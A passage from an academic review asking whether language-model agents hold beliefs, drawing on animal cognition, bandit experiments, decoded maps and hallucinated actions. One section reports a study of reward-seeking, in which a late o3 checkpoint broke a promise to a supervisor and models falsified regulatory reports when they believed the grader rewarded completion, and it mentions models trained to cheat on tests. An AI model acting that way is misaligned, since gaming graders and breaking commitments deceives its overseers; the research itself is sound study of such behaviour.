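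The prompted and fine-tuned models acted alike, so the smart-oven code alone could not have distinguished them, but they responded differently to pressure. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The fine-tuned models mostly kept to the claim, while the prompted ones often gave it up. The prompted models' activations also suggested that they represented the claim as false. These models seem to have accepted the claim in Friedman and Duede's sense, acting on it without believing it.

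Resistance to argument is good evidence of belief only up to a point. If Helton is right that a believer must be able to revise a belief in response to strong evidence, a model that defends a falsehood against every objection looks less like a believer. Some models were also inconsistent. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This model seems to fit Schwitzgebel's description of in-between believing.

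### Opposite beliefs about what a grader wants

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to find out what a model was trying to achieve. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. The model might learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, even if its users or developers want something else. Nobody can detect this from the model's behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the users and developers want.

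The researchers first tried teaching models what a single party preferred, but this made the models' beliefs and desires hard to tell apart. A model that starts using a certain style of code after learning that the grader likes it may want to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like the style and want to please them. So the researchers trained two copies of a model on documents that tell opposite stories. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and in the other the two preferences are swapped. The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models respond, so that the models have no behaviour to imitate.

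In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The researchers tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

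Both versions learned from the same documents, so they probably differed in how much the grader's approval mattered to them. We would expect this if belief and desire explain the models' actions, since learning what the grader wants should change a model's actions only if the model aims to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that the late version had absorbed the documents better, and found none adequate.

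Their experiments on coding style support that conclusion. They used documents that set two parties at odds over matters such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Across four versions of o3 and 14 evaluations, the grader's influence generally grew with training, but the size of the effect changed little when the disagreement was between two of the other parties. If training had made the models better at absorbing the documents, that effect should have changed too.

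The researchers had first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four evaluations. They also applied the method to models that had learned to cheat on tests. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, swapping the preferences in the documents shifted one feature of its code by 33 percentage points in the grader's favour before this training and by 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15.

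The promise test resembled situations in the documents, so the models may have learned a fairly narrow lesson. But the same pattern appeared in another test, in which a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Together with Slocum and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that models can use what they have learned in tasks that their training documents did not set. In both studies, however, the researchers changed the models' parameters, whereas the scrub jays discovered for themselves that their food had decayed at an unexpected rate and changed their searches.

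### Language models in tasks designed for animals

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argue that AI researchers should borrow methods from the study of animals. Tests designed for people can overstate or understate an AI system's abilities, and animal researchers have dealt with similar problems for decades. Animal tasks also rely less on verbal instructions.

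An early attempt used Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena with walls, ramps and coloured balls that serve as food. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro 40 tasks that 59 children aged six to ten had already done. The models could fetch food in the simplest tasks but rarely managed the harder ones, and the children did better overall. The models' poor results may be partly due to the clumsy way they had to control their movement. A model wrote a short script of movements and received one image after the script had finished, so if it turned all the way around, it could miss food it had turned past. The results are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable.

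*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine standard rodent experiments into grids of text characters. The models received no description of the task and had to discover what brought reward. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials on average, compared with 38.0% for random movement and about 78.9% for rodents. The rodent figure is only a rough guide, because Bugaud estimated it from published learning curves obtained under other conditions. Some tasks were also easier than the originals. In the water maze, for example, a mouse has to remember where the platform is, but the text version showed the platform as a symbol on the grid.

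One of the harder tasks is a maze with eight arms, four of which contain food. The agent has to collect all the food without returning to an arm it has emptied, so it must keep track of facts that its own actions change. The best of the smaller, openly available models succeeded in 10% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all of them. Models could write themselves short notes between moves, so the memory of which arms were empty may belong to the whole system, including the notes, rather than to the model alone.

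Other tasks in CheeseBench cannot distinguish belief from habit. A simple program that learns how much reward each move brings in each situation succeeded in 98% of trials in a lever-pressing task. It also succeeded in every trial of a task in which the agent must move to another compartment when a signal warns of punishment, so success in these tasks does not require beliefs. Most of the leading models succeeded in only 10% to 40% of trials in the second task, but this does not show that they lack beliefs, since they may have been slower to act when rewards were unclear. The lever-pressing task would suit a devaluation test well, but in Bugaud's description the reward never loses its value.

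*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) compares models with Tolman and Honzik's rats. Models that first explored without reward and then trained with it did slightly better than models that received rewards throughout. But in tasks that involved operating a computer's screen, these models had already improved before the rewards began, whereas the rats showed what they knew only once they had a reason to use it.

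### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove mathematically that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. More exactly, anyone who knew what the agent would do for every goal could work out the probability that each action leads to each result.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their results never change. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, such as reaching one place and then another, and either-or combinations of these sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is between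 0 and 1.

The proof uses the agent's choices to infer probabilities. For example, suppose we want to find the probability *p* that pressing a button opens a door. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. Stepping left first succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times in the next ten presses, and stepping right first succeeds if it opens more than *r* times. We raise *r* from zero to ten and see when the agent switches from right to left. If *p* is 0.7, the door opens at most six times with probability 0.35 and at most seven times with probability 0.62. An ideal agent therefore steps right when *r* is six and left when it is seven, so we can infer that *p* is close to 0.7.

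Doing the same for every action and result gives the complete model. If *p̂* is the estimate we obtain from the agent's choices, its error satisfies

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

With *p* = 0.7, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07, and it shrinks as the goals get longer. The theorem does not hold for an agent that can achieve only one-step goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but we may not be able to infer from its choices how likely each outcome is. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see everything about their situation.

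It is unclear whether any language-model agent meets the theorem's conditions. Frequent failure is a fairly small problem, since raising δ from zero to one half makes the bound only about 1.4 times as large. The harder condition to meet is reaching the standard on every goal of the specified kind. METR's figures come from a selection of tasks, and an agent could do well on these and badly on many others.

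Even an agent that meets the conditions may not have beliefs. Richens and colleagues conclude that its activations must encode a world model, because its choices depend on its activations. But an enormous table listing the right response to every goal would meet the theorem's conditions too. We could calculate *p* from the table, although no entry contained *p* and the system never used it to choose a response. An interpretationist might still credit the system with a belief about the door, since the belief would make sense of its choices. A representationalist would want researchers to find an internal state that represents *p*, alter it and see whether the choices change, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board.

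The theorem also concerns general knowledge of what actions do, whereas many everyday beliefs are about particular facts, such as which cupboard the dog food is in. Because it assumes that the probabilities never change, it does not show whether an agent would notice if the door jammed. Ye's agents faced such a change when a tool that had been working became unreliable, and some of them kept using it.

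## Exploration and information-seeking as signs of represented uncertainty

An agent that suspects a door has jammed can try the handle before planning a route through it. Because this does not bring the agent closer to its goal, it makes sense only if the agent is unsure whether the door will open and would go another way if it did not.

Looking before choosing can be better evidence of belief than choosing well. Suppose a dog hears its owner put the dog food away but does not see which of two cupboards it goes into. If the dog walks to the right cupboard, it may have guessed. But suppose it sniffs at both cupboards first when it has not seen where the food went, and goes straight to the right one when it has. Luck does not explain that difference, so something in the dog changes with what it has and has not seen, and affects what it does.

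Being ignorant is different from representing one's ignorance. An ant that carries out a dead nestmate lacks nearly all the facts about it, but the ant's behaviour doesn't depend on which facts it lacks. An agent represents its uncertainty if it has an internal state that reflects how much it knows about some matter and guides its behaviour. Degrees of belief require something like this, since a person who thinks rain is 60% likely must differ in some way from a person who is sure it will rain.

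### What a look is worth

The value of information is the gain in expected payoff from learning something before choosing. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) explains that this value comes from the agent's ability to adapt its action to what it learns.

Suppose one of two boxes contains $100 and the other is empty. The agent may keep the contents of one box, and its evidence makes it 70% likely that the money is in box A. If it chooses without looking, it should take A, which is worth 0.7 × $100 = $70 on average. If it looks inside A first, it will know where the money is and get $100 for certain. Looking is therefore worth $30. A rational agent pays to look if the price is below $30 and takes A without looking if the price is higher.

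In general, if *p* is the probability of the likelier box and *V* is the prize, a look is worth

*V* − *pV* = (1 − *p*)*V*.

A look is worth $50 when the two boxes are equally likely and $5 when box A is 95% likely. A prize ten times as large makes the look worth ten times as much, but a second look is worth nothing.

An uncertain agent has reason to pay for information only if the information could improve its choice. Suppose the agent cannot look but can buy a tip. If the tip is right 80% of the time, following it wins $80 on average, $10 more than taking A without a tip, so the tip is worth $10. A tip that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the agent would do better to take A regardless of the tip.

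These figures assume that the agent cares about money in proportion to the amount. Someone who hated leaving with nothing might pay $35 to look. We therefore learn more from how an agent's searching changes with the odds, the prize and the price than from the exact price at which it stops.

### Four reasons for looking

Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests before it edits the login page. It may do this because it does not know which file is at fault. Or it may do it out of habit, because runs that began this way received more reward in training. It may be following instructions in the harness. It may also have run the tests by chance, since software usually picks among the likely tokens partly at random, so an agent sometimes runs a test it would normally skip.

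If represented uncertainty causes an agent to look for information, the agent should look more when it knows less and when a mistake would do more harm, and less when looking takes more time or effort. A fixed habit of looking continues regardless of these factors. Looking that only follows an instruction to run the tests does too, but it should stop when the experimenter deletes the instruction. An agent that looks at random does so about as often when it has nothing to learn as when it has a lot to learn.

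The causes are harder to separate if the agent was told to check *when unsure* rather than every time, because it can follow that instruction only if it has some way of telling when it is unsure. They are also harder to separate if a habit depends on circumstances. An agent might have learned to run the tests whenever a file has an unfamiliar name, which would look like sensitivity to uncertainty as long as unfamiliar names were the only source of it. To check for this, the experimenter can make the agent uncertain in several other ways, such as by removing an error message or adding two contradictory notes, and see whether each leads to more checking.

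### Choosing between options with unknown payoffs

Most experiments on exploration by language models use bandit tasks, in which the player chooses repeatedly among several options and sees only the reward from the one it chose. A player that always chooses the option with the best rewards so far may therefore never discover a better one.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 five buttons to press. One button produced a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early and never returned to it, even though each run lasted 500 rounds. In a few set-ups, the model failed in the opposite way by pressing all the buttons about equally often until the end.

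The only set-up that worked well used GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted it should explore, summarised the average payoff of each button, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers turned off the randomness in token selection, so chance does not explain GPT-4's exploration, though the hint may explain some of it. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) also reports that models often settled early on a worse option unless the prompt directly told them to explore.

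More recent models can be just as rigid. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes a task with two equally good options. People divided their choices about evenly, but DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 nearly always started with the same option and stayed with it. With little randomness in their output, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In a version where one option was better, extra randomness made Gemini try both options more, but not when it had something to learn. It switched after 32% of its wins and chose the better option 65% of the time, down from 98%.

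Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, separate random exploration from directed exploration, in which the player favours the options it knows least about. They fit each player's choices with a formula in which the probability of choosing option *k* is proportional to

exp(*β*[*Q*ₖ + *φS*ₖ + *ρR*ₖ]).

*Q*ₖ is the payoff a good learner would expect from the option after the rounds so far, and *S*ₖ is how uncertain that learner would be about it. *R*ₖ is 1 if the player chose the option last time and 0 otherwise. A low *β* means the choices are fairly random, and a high *ρ* means the player tends to repeat itself. *φ* measures directed exploration. Suppose a familiar option has an expected payoff of 50 and an uncertainty of 2, while a less familiar one has 48 and 8. Leaving aside any tendency to repeat, a player with a *φ* of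 zero will favour the familiar option. With a *φ* of 0.5, the totals are 51 and 52, so the player will favour the less familiar one.

In a game with two options and ten rounds, models that answered without reasoning showed less directed exploration than people. Reasoning increased it, and o3-mini exceeded the human level. In a game of 300 rounds with four options whose payoffs drifted over time, reasoning still made the models more sensitive to uncertainty, but they explored far less effectively than people. Several had a negative *φ*, meaning they tended to avoid the options they knew least about.

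A positive *φ* fits part of the pattern that represented uncertainty predicts. However, *S*ₖ is the uncertainty of an ideal learner, which the researchers calculate from the player's history. A player could also have a positive *φ* by following a simple rule such as "try whatever you have tried least", which requires only a record of its past choices. These games also have no separate penalty for looking, so they cannot show whether a model would stop looking once the penalty outweighed the value of the information.

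### Whether the price of looking matters

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, come closest to the example of the two boxes. They showed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, three boxes, one of which held a prize. The model could check a box or commit itself to one, and every check multiplied the prize by a number *γ* between 0 and 1. The best policy is to commit once some box has a probability above *γ*, and otherwise to check the likeliest box. (In the two-box example, a *γ* of 0.7 has the same effect as a price of $30.)

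When the prompt stated the probabilities and the model reasoned before acting, it followed the best policy in 94% of 100 games. With reasoning turned off, it did so in 20%. So a small model can work out whether a look is worthwhile if the prompt tells it in numbers how uncertain it should be. It is harder for a model to judge this from its own knowledge.

Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B factual questions that it could answer from memory or by looking up the answer, which carried a penalty. Without reasoning, it looked up 98% of the answers, regardless of the size of the penalty. With reasoning, it looked up 61%, but the penalty still had only a weak influence. It tended to answer from memory if it came up with a plausible candidate and to look the answer up otherwise. This is at least a crude response to the state of its own knowledge.

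In Ding and colleagues' coding task, the model had to read a data file without being told its format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run code based on a guess. The relative penalties for testing and running code varied, but the model always ran a test first, even after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for keeping penalties low, which looks like a fixed habit. When the researchers gave it estimates of the likely format, based on the file's name, the model sometimes ran the code first, and it became more cautious as the penalty for running code increased.

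Supplying an estimate also made a difference in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), in which models chose a series of experiments. How strongly a model's written reasoning favoured exploring was unrelated to its actual exploration on two of three measures, and only weakly related on the third. All three relations were positive when the model had a tool that estimated uncertainty. In such cases the whole system represents the uncertainty, but the language model may be relying on a number it could not have produced itself.

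An agent's decision to stop searching matters as much as its decision to start. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant paragraphs. After several useless results in a row, another search is less likely to help, so an agent that takes this into account should become more likely to stop. An agent that always stops after a certain number of steps could look the same, so the researchers compared decisions at the same step, some after only useless results and others after an earlier useful result.

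None of the four open models stopped more often after an unbroken run of useless results, although they recognised nearly all of these results as useless. Finding something useful gives an agent a separate reason to answer, but when the researchers controlled for this, the smaller models still did not respond to the run. These models mostly answered on the last action the prompt allowed, whether the limit was eight or sixteen. Adding a price for each search did not change this. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that stopped partly in response to the evidence without any prompting. It was 12 percentage points more likely to stop at a given step if the tool had been failing from the start than if the tool had begun to fail later.

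Training can make agents more sensitive to cost. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a model could spend points to inspect any of 14 options before choosing one. In one example, an untrained and a trained version both found the same leading option early on. The untrained version inspected all 14 and spent 134 points to win 93. The trained version stopped after spending 27 points on eight inspections, and gave as its reason that it was unlikely to find anything much better. This is a single pair of runs, but the trained version behaved as an agent should if it weighs the value of more information against its cost.

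The same calculation applies when an agent can ask a person. If a programmer asks for a repair to "the login page" and the project has two, the agent should ask which one when a wrong guess would waste more of the programmer's time than the question. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an agent weighs the expected benefit of a question against the burden on the user. In four settings, including medical diagnosis and booking flights, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. Because the researchers built the comparison into the method, its success does not show that a model would ask sensible questions without the method. According to Ding and colleagues, ChatGPT's Deep Research feature always asks one round of clarifying questions before it starts searching. An agent that asked because it was unsure would skip the questions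 when a request was clear.

### What an agent can do and what it is willing to do

An agent that represents its uncertainty may still not look for information, because it is unable to use what it would find or unwilling to make the effort. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues try to separate ability from willingness. In one of their tasks, the model must choose two blocks from a set of three, four or five to build the tallest possible tower. It does not know the blocks' heights, which are between 5 and 10 cm, but it can measure each block as often as it likes, with a random error that is typically about 10% of the height. The prompt includes a note that repeated measurements give a better estimate.

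To find out what each model was capable of, the researchers also asked it just to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors on that task to simulate the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the main one. A model's goal-directedness is then

(actual result − result of choosing at random) / (result with full use of ability − result of choosing at random).

If random choices give towers averaging 15 cm and full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm, a model whose towers average 16.5 cm scores 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its ability allows.

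Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Some reduction is reasonable, because the exact height of a block matters less when the only question is whether to use it. But most models also built worse towers than they were capable of. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the problem of interpretation remains.

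Gemini 1.5 Pro's comment suggests that it had registered how unreliable its readings were, even though it did not act on this. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish tasks quickly. Such a model would have a reason to avoid measuring, even if the task mentions no penalty for it. This is the problem of belief and desire again, since a failure to look shows that an agent believes it knows enough only if we know how much it wants to avoid looking. A model may also be unable to combine several readings into a better estimate, in which case another reading would not help it.

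An agent's failure to search for information is weak evidence that it doesn't represent uncertainty, unless the experimenter has some idea of the agent's other goals and has shown that the agent can use the information. If the agent searches more when the information is more valuable, that is stronger evidence that it does represent uncertainty, because few other explanations predict this pattern.

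### Noisy measurements and newer models

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a simulated laboratory with a limit of 60 measurements. Each model searched for the best of 160,000 candidates and could use a measurement to test a new candidate or re-test an old one. Re-testing can help show whether a high reading was luck, but it leaves one fewer measurement for finding a better candidate.

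On an artificial set of candidates, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements on re-tests. Two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38%, and ended up with better candidates. When the researchers made every reading exact, so that a re-test could reveal nothing new, the three models still used half to nearly all of their measurements on re-tests.

A further experiment suggests that the models re-tested because they ran out of new candidates to try, even though the re-testing looks like a habit of checking. Most new candidates did not work, and the simulation rejected orders for them. When the researchers gave the three models a list of ten untried candidates, the models re-tested much less. Giving them a running summary of their readings made hardly any difference. Running out of candidates is a cause of search that has little to do with uncertainty,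 habit, instructions or chance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite fault. It used only 14% of its measurements for re-tests, and in 78% of its runs on the artificial set it chose a candidate it had measured only once. The problem was not a lack of deliberation, since it sometimes produced more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning before a single round of measurements.

GPT-6.1 Sol used 44% of its measurements for re-tests on the artificial set, but only 19% and 24% on two sets based on real proteins. At the ordinary level of noise, re-testing is useful on the artificial set, where the best candidates are almost equally good, but not on the protein sets, where they are further apart. So GPT-6.1 Sol re-tested more where the readings left more doubt about which candidate was best, and no other model cut its re-testing as much on both protein sets. However, it still re-tested more than the best scripted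 strategies, and the sets differ in other ways that might explain the change. An experimenter could settle this by changing only the noise and seeing whether GPT-6.1 Sol's re-testing rose and fell with it.

A search can also fail because the agent looks where it has nothing left to learn. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, mainly study mazes that an agent can see in full, but they first tried mazes partly hidden by fog. The agent could see up to three cells away, and any cell it had seen stayed visible. Both GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced their steps for no reason and headed for dead ends they had already seen, and GPT-OSS-20B also ran into walls. Both models reasoned almost entirely about the next step, even though GPT-OSS-20B had a record of its earlier moves.

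Arghal and colleagues describe these faults without reporting how often they occurred, and suspect that the models had not trained on similar problems. Returning to a known dead end yields no new information, but a model that keeps track of which cells it has not seen might still do it because it plans badly. In a simpler test, the model would choose between two corridors of equal length, one already explored and the other still in fog. If it usually chose the one in fog, poor planning would be the more likely explanation for its wandering in larger mazes.

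GPT-5.1-Thinking is older than GPT-6.1 Sol, so newer models may do better in the fog. Claude Opus 4.7's success in Bugaud's eight-arm maze gives some reason to expect this, though that maze is much simpler.

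## Whether an agent's errors reveal a false picture of its surroundings

An agent that walks into a dead end may have planned badly, or it may have thought the passage was open. The difference matters because an agent can misrepresent its surroundings only if it represents them in the first place. A false belief should lead to mistakes that would have been the right actions if the belief were true, as when the scrub jays dug for food that was gone.

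The water maze, a standard test for rats, shows how to recognise such mistakes. *Constitutive hippocampal cholesterol loss underlies poor cognition in old rodents* describes a version in which a rat swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. After four days of training, the experimenters remove the platform and let the rat swim for 60 seconds. A rat swimming at random would spend about 15 seconds in each quarter of the pool, while one that expected to find the platform would spend much longer in the quarter where it used to be. Because the rat started from different sides during training, a fixed series of turns would not take it to the right quarter.

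In *Hippocampal CA1 activity correlated with the distance to the goal*, a rat digs for food in one of four wells, and the experimenters later move the food to another well. Three wells are then wrong, so a rat that erred at random would choose the old one in a third of its errors. If it chooses the old well much more often than that, it may still expect food there.

The rat may also be returning out of habit. But a false belief should affect more than one action, and it should change when the rat gets good evidence against it. So when an agent makes a mistake, we can ask whether its later actions would make sense if the falsehood were true, and whether it changes course once it learns the truth.

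### Moves that fit a decoded map

Arghal and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. In their main experiments, the model navigated square grids with sides of 7 to 15 cells, written as text with one symbol per cell. It could see the whole grid at every step, unlike in the foggy mazes. It reasoned briefly in writing before each move up, down, left or right. On grids without obstacles, all its moves were on a shortest path to the goal, but in the densest mazes only two thirds were. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not simply favouring one direction.

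The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They trained a probe to use these activations and a cell's coordinates to classify the cell as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the grid. Repeating this for every cell produces a decoded map, a reconstruction of the grid from the activations. The probe classified about 70% of cells correctly. Its best estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were off by less than two steps on average, but it often missed walls.

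Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the true grid and on the decoded map, and scored the model's moves against both. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

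*Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* reports a similar finding in mice. A mouse searched for a lever in the dark and then headed home. Its grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, had a firing pattern that drifted out of alignment during the search. The direction of the drift predicted which way the mouse would veer off course on its way home.

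### How many matches chance would produce

A wrong move can match the decoded map by chance. If the goal is up and to the right of the agent, with no walls in between, two of the four possible moves bring the agent closer, so a random move is right half the time. If the goal is straight ahead, or the maze has only one route, only one move is right. A map unrelated to the model's choices would therefore match between 25% and 50% of its moves.

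This is only a rough guide, because the decoded map resembles the true grid. A wrong move can match the decoded map only where the two imply different moves, and every wrong move might match it where they imply opposite moves.

By this standard, the results for grids with few walls are impressive. At the two lowest densities that produced any errors, 88.4% and 82.4% of wrong moves fitted the decoded map. But the model got only about 6% and 11% of its moves wrong on these grids. In the densest mazes it got a third of its moves wrong, and 37.4% of those errors fitted the map, which chance could explain. If the model made equal numbers of moves at each density, about 51% of all its wrong moves fitted the map.

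A better comparison would score the same wrong moves against altered maps. An experimenter could keep the decoded walls and place the goal as far from the true goal as the decoded one was, but in a random direction. If the unaltered map matched far more of the errors than the altered maps did, luck would not be a good explanation for the match.

### Why the true grid fits better overall

About 87% of the model's moves were right on the true grid, and 82.5% were right on the decoded map. If the model had acted on the decoded map, its moves should have fit that map better than they fit the true grid.

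Out of 100 moves, then, about 13 were wrong on the true grid, and seven or eight of those were right on the decoded map. Since only 82.5 moves in total were right on the decoded map, about 12 must have been right on the true grid but wrong on the decoded map. The map therefore makes more correct moves look wrong than it explains errors. These figures are rough because they come from averages over different grids, but Arghal and colleagues also report that most of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid.

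The researchers suggest that the decoded map is too definite. The probe often gives several neighbouring cells a good chance of holding the goal, and they kept only the likeliest. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the model's moves fitted the decoded maps better than the true grid. However, extra candidates also make it easier for a move to fit. With a possible goal on every side of the agent, any move would fit, so this improvement needs a comparison with chance too.

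A simpler explanation is that the model could still read the grid. The researchers took the activations before the model reasoned, and while reasoning it could use details of the text that the probe had missed. The mouse in the dark could not see its surroundings. Some errors in the decoded map may also come from the probe rather than the model. An experimenter could avoid much of this uncertainty by moving a wall after the model had read the grid, without showing it the new version. The model's information would then be false in a known way, like that of a rat whose food has moved.

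Arghal and colleagues also edited the model's activations, as Li and colleagues had done with the Othello model. They paired small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves, then copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying activations at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying them at all layers did, if it was done at the grid symbols or just before the answer. In 144 control cases, where both grids called for the same move, the model's move stayed the same.

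Neither result settles whether the model uses the map. Copying every layer at the grid's symbols is much like giving the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer may simply transfer the decision. The failures at single layers do not rule out that the model uses the map, because it may spread the information over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues suspect. So far, researchers can read a map from the activations but have not shown that it guides the model's moves, which Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" condition requires.

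The evidence from mice is stronger. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, researchers stimulated place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. When the researchers activated cells that normally fire near a reward, the mice began to lick before they reached it, as if they were already there. Stimulating cells for the start of the track did not have this effect.

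### A key with no door to open

Arghal and colleagues also built grids in which a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first, which it did every time. They then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model took this key in 67.3% of runs.

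A false belief could explain the detours. The prompt still said that keys open doors, and its example grid contained both, so the model may have believed there was a door ahead. But then it should have fetched the key nearly every time, as it did when there was a door. Perhaps it believed this only in some runs. If so, its written reasoning in those runs should mention a door, and telling it that the grid has none should end the detours.

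Or the model may have wanted the key as well as the goal it was given. If so, it should keep collecting keys after learning that there is no door, and accept a longer detour if it wants the key enough. The layout with two routes fits this explanation, since reaching the key there required no extra steps and the model took it much more often. But a model indifferent to the key would also have passed it about half the time.

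Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and so moves towards them. It may do this without believing that it needs this key or having any lasting desire for it. Such an association could divert a few of the model's moves without making it fetch the key in most runs, which is roughly what happened.

The 75% figure is less striking than it looks, because about half of all stray moves would go towards the key by chance. From most cells, two of the four directions lead closer to it. The model also made few stray moves. An experimenter could give the key an invented name and symbol but keep the rules the same. The model's tendency to stray towards it should then disappear if it came from an association with the word "key" rather than from a false belief that there was a door to unlock.

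### Buttons and files that do not exist

In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), an agent is told to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and it tries to click "Submit". The paper treats this as a false belief about the page rather than a planning error, in which the agent's beliefs are correct but it chooses the wrong action. The attempted click alone cannot show which it is, because the agent may just have repeated a word from its instructions. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) has a single category for actions that misrepresent what the agent has observed and actions that disregard it, but only the first kind clearly involves a false belief.

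Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied such errors on live websites. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a list of the actions available on each page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. Most often, it tried to use an element with a name like "Search" or "Find" that fit its plan but was not on the page. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist, although it could have clicked a link marked "Shop".

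The model seems to have planned as if the page had a search box. But if it believed there was one, we might expect its internal state to resemble its state on a page that had one. Given one valid and one invalid action, a probe of its internal state could pick out the invalid one 80% of the time, before the model had written anything. So the model may have registered the mismatch and failed to use it, though the probe may have detected something else, such as an unfamiliar kind of page.

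Aghzal and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the direction the probe had found, which corrected as many as 85% of the invalid actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Much of this effect disappeared when they changed the format of the list, so the direction probably does not represent whether the page has a certain element. They also scored each action separately, so their results don't show whether the model carried on as though its search had worked. A model that believed the search box was there should next have looked for a list of cars.

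Coding agents leave a clearer record of what happens after they act, because a command that names a missing file usually produces an error. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, examined 4,398 runs of one coding agent and found that 9,595 tool calls, about 8% of the total, relied on something untrue. Most involved missing files or missing parts of Python programs. In one case, the agent looked for the folder "src" inside "textual" when "textual" was inside "src".

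Some of these mistakes are sensible guesses, and agents often corrected them. When the researchers could follow a particular target, agents that recovered did so in a median of three steps. Shan and colleagues also built a program that checks a command before it runs and reports exactly what is missing. With this message, agents corrected about 95% of the faulty commands.

We would expect such a quick response to evidence if the agent had been mistaken about the project. But a model could also have learned to replace whatever name appears in an error message. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to look at other commands that depend on the same fact. An agent that has learned where "textual" is should also go there when it later needs a different file from the same folder.

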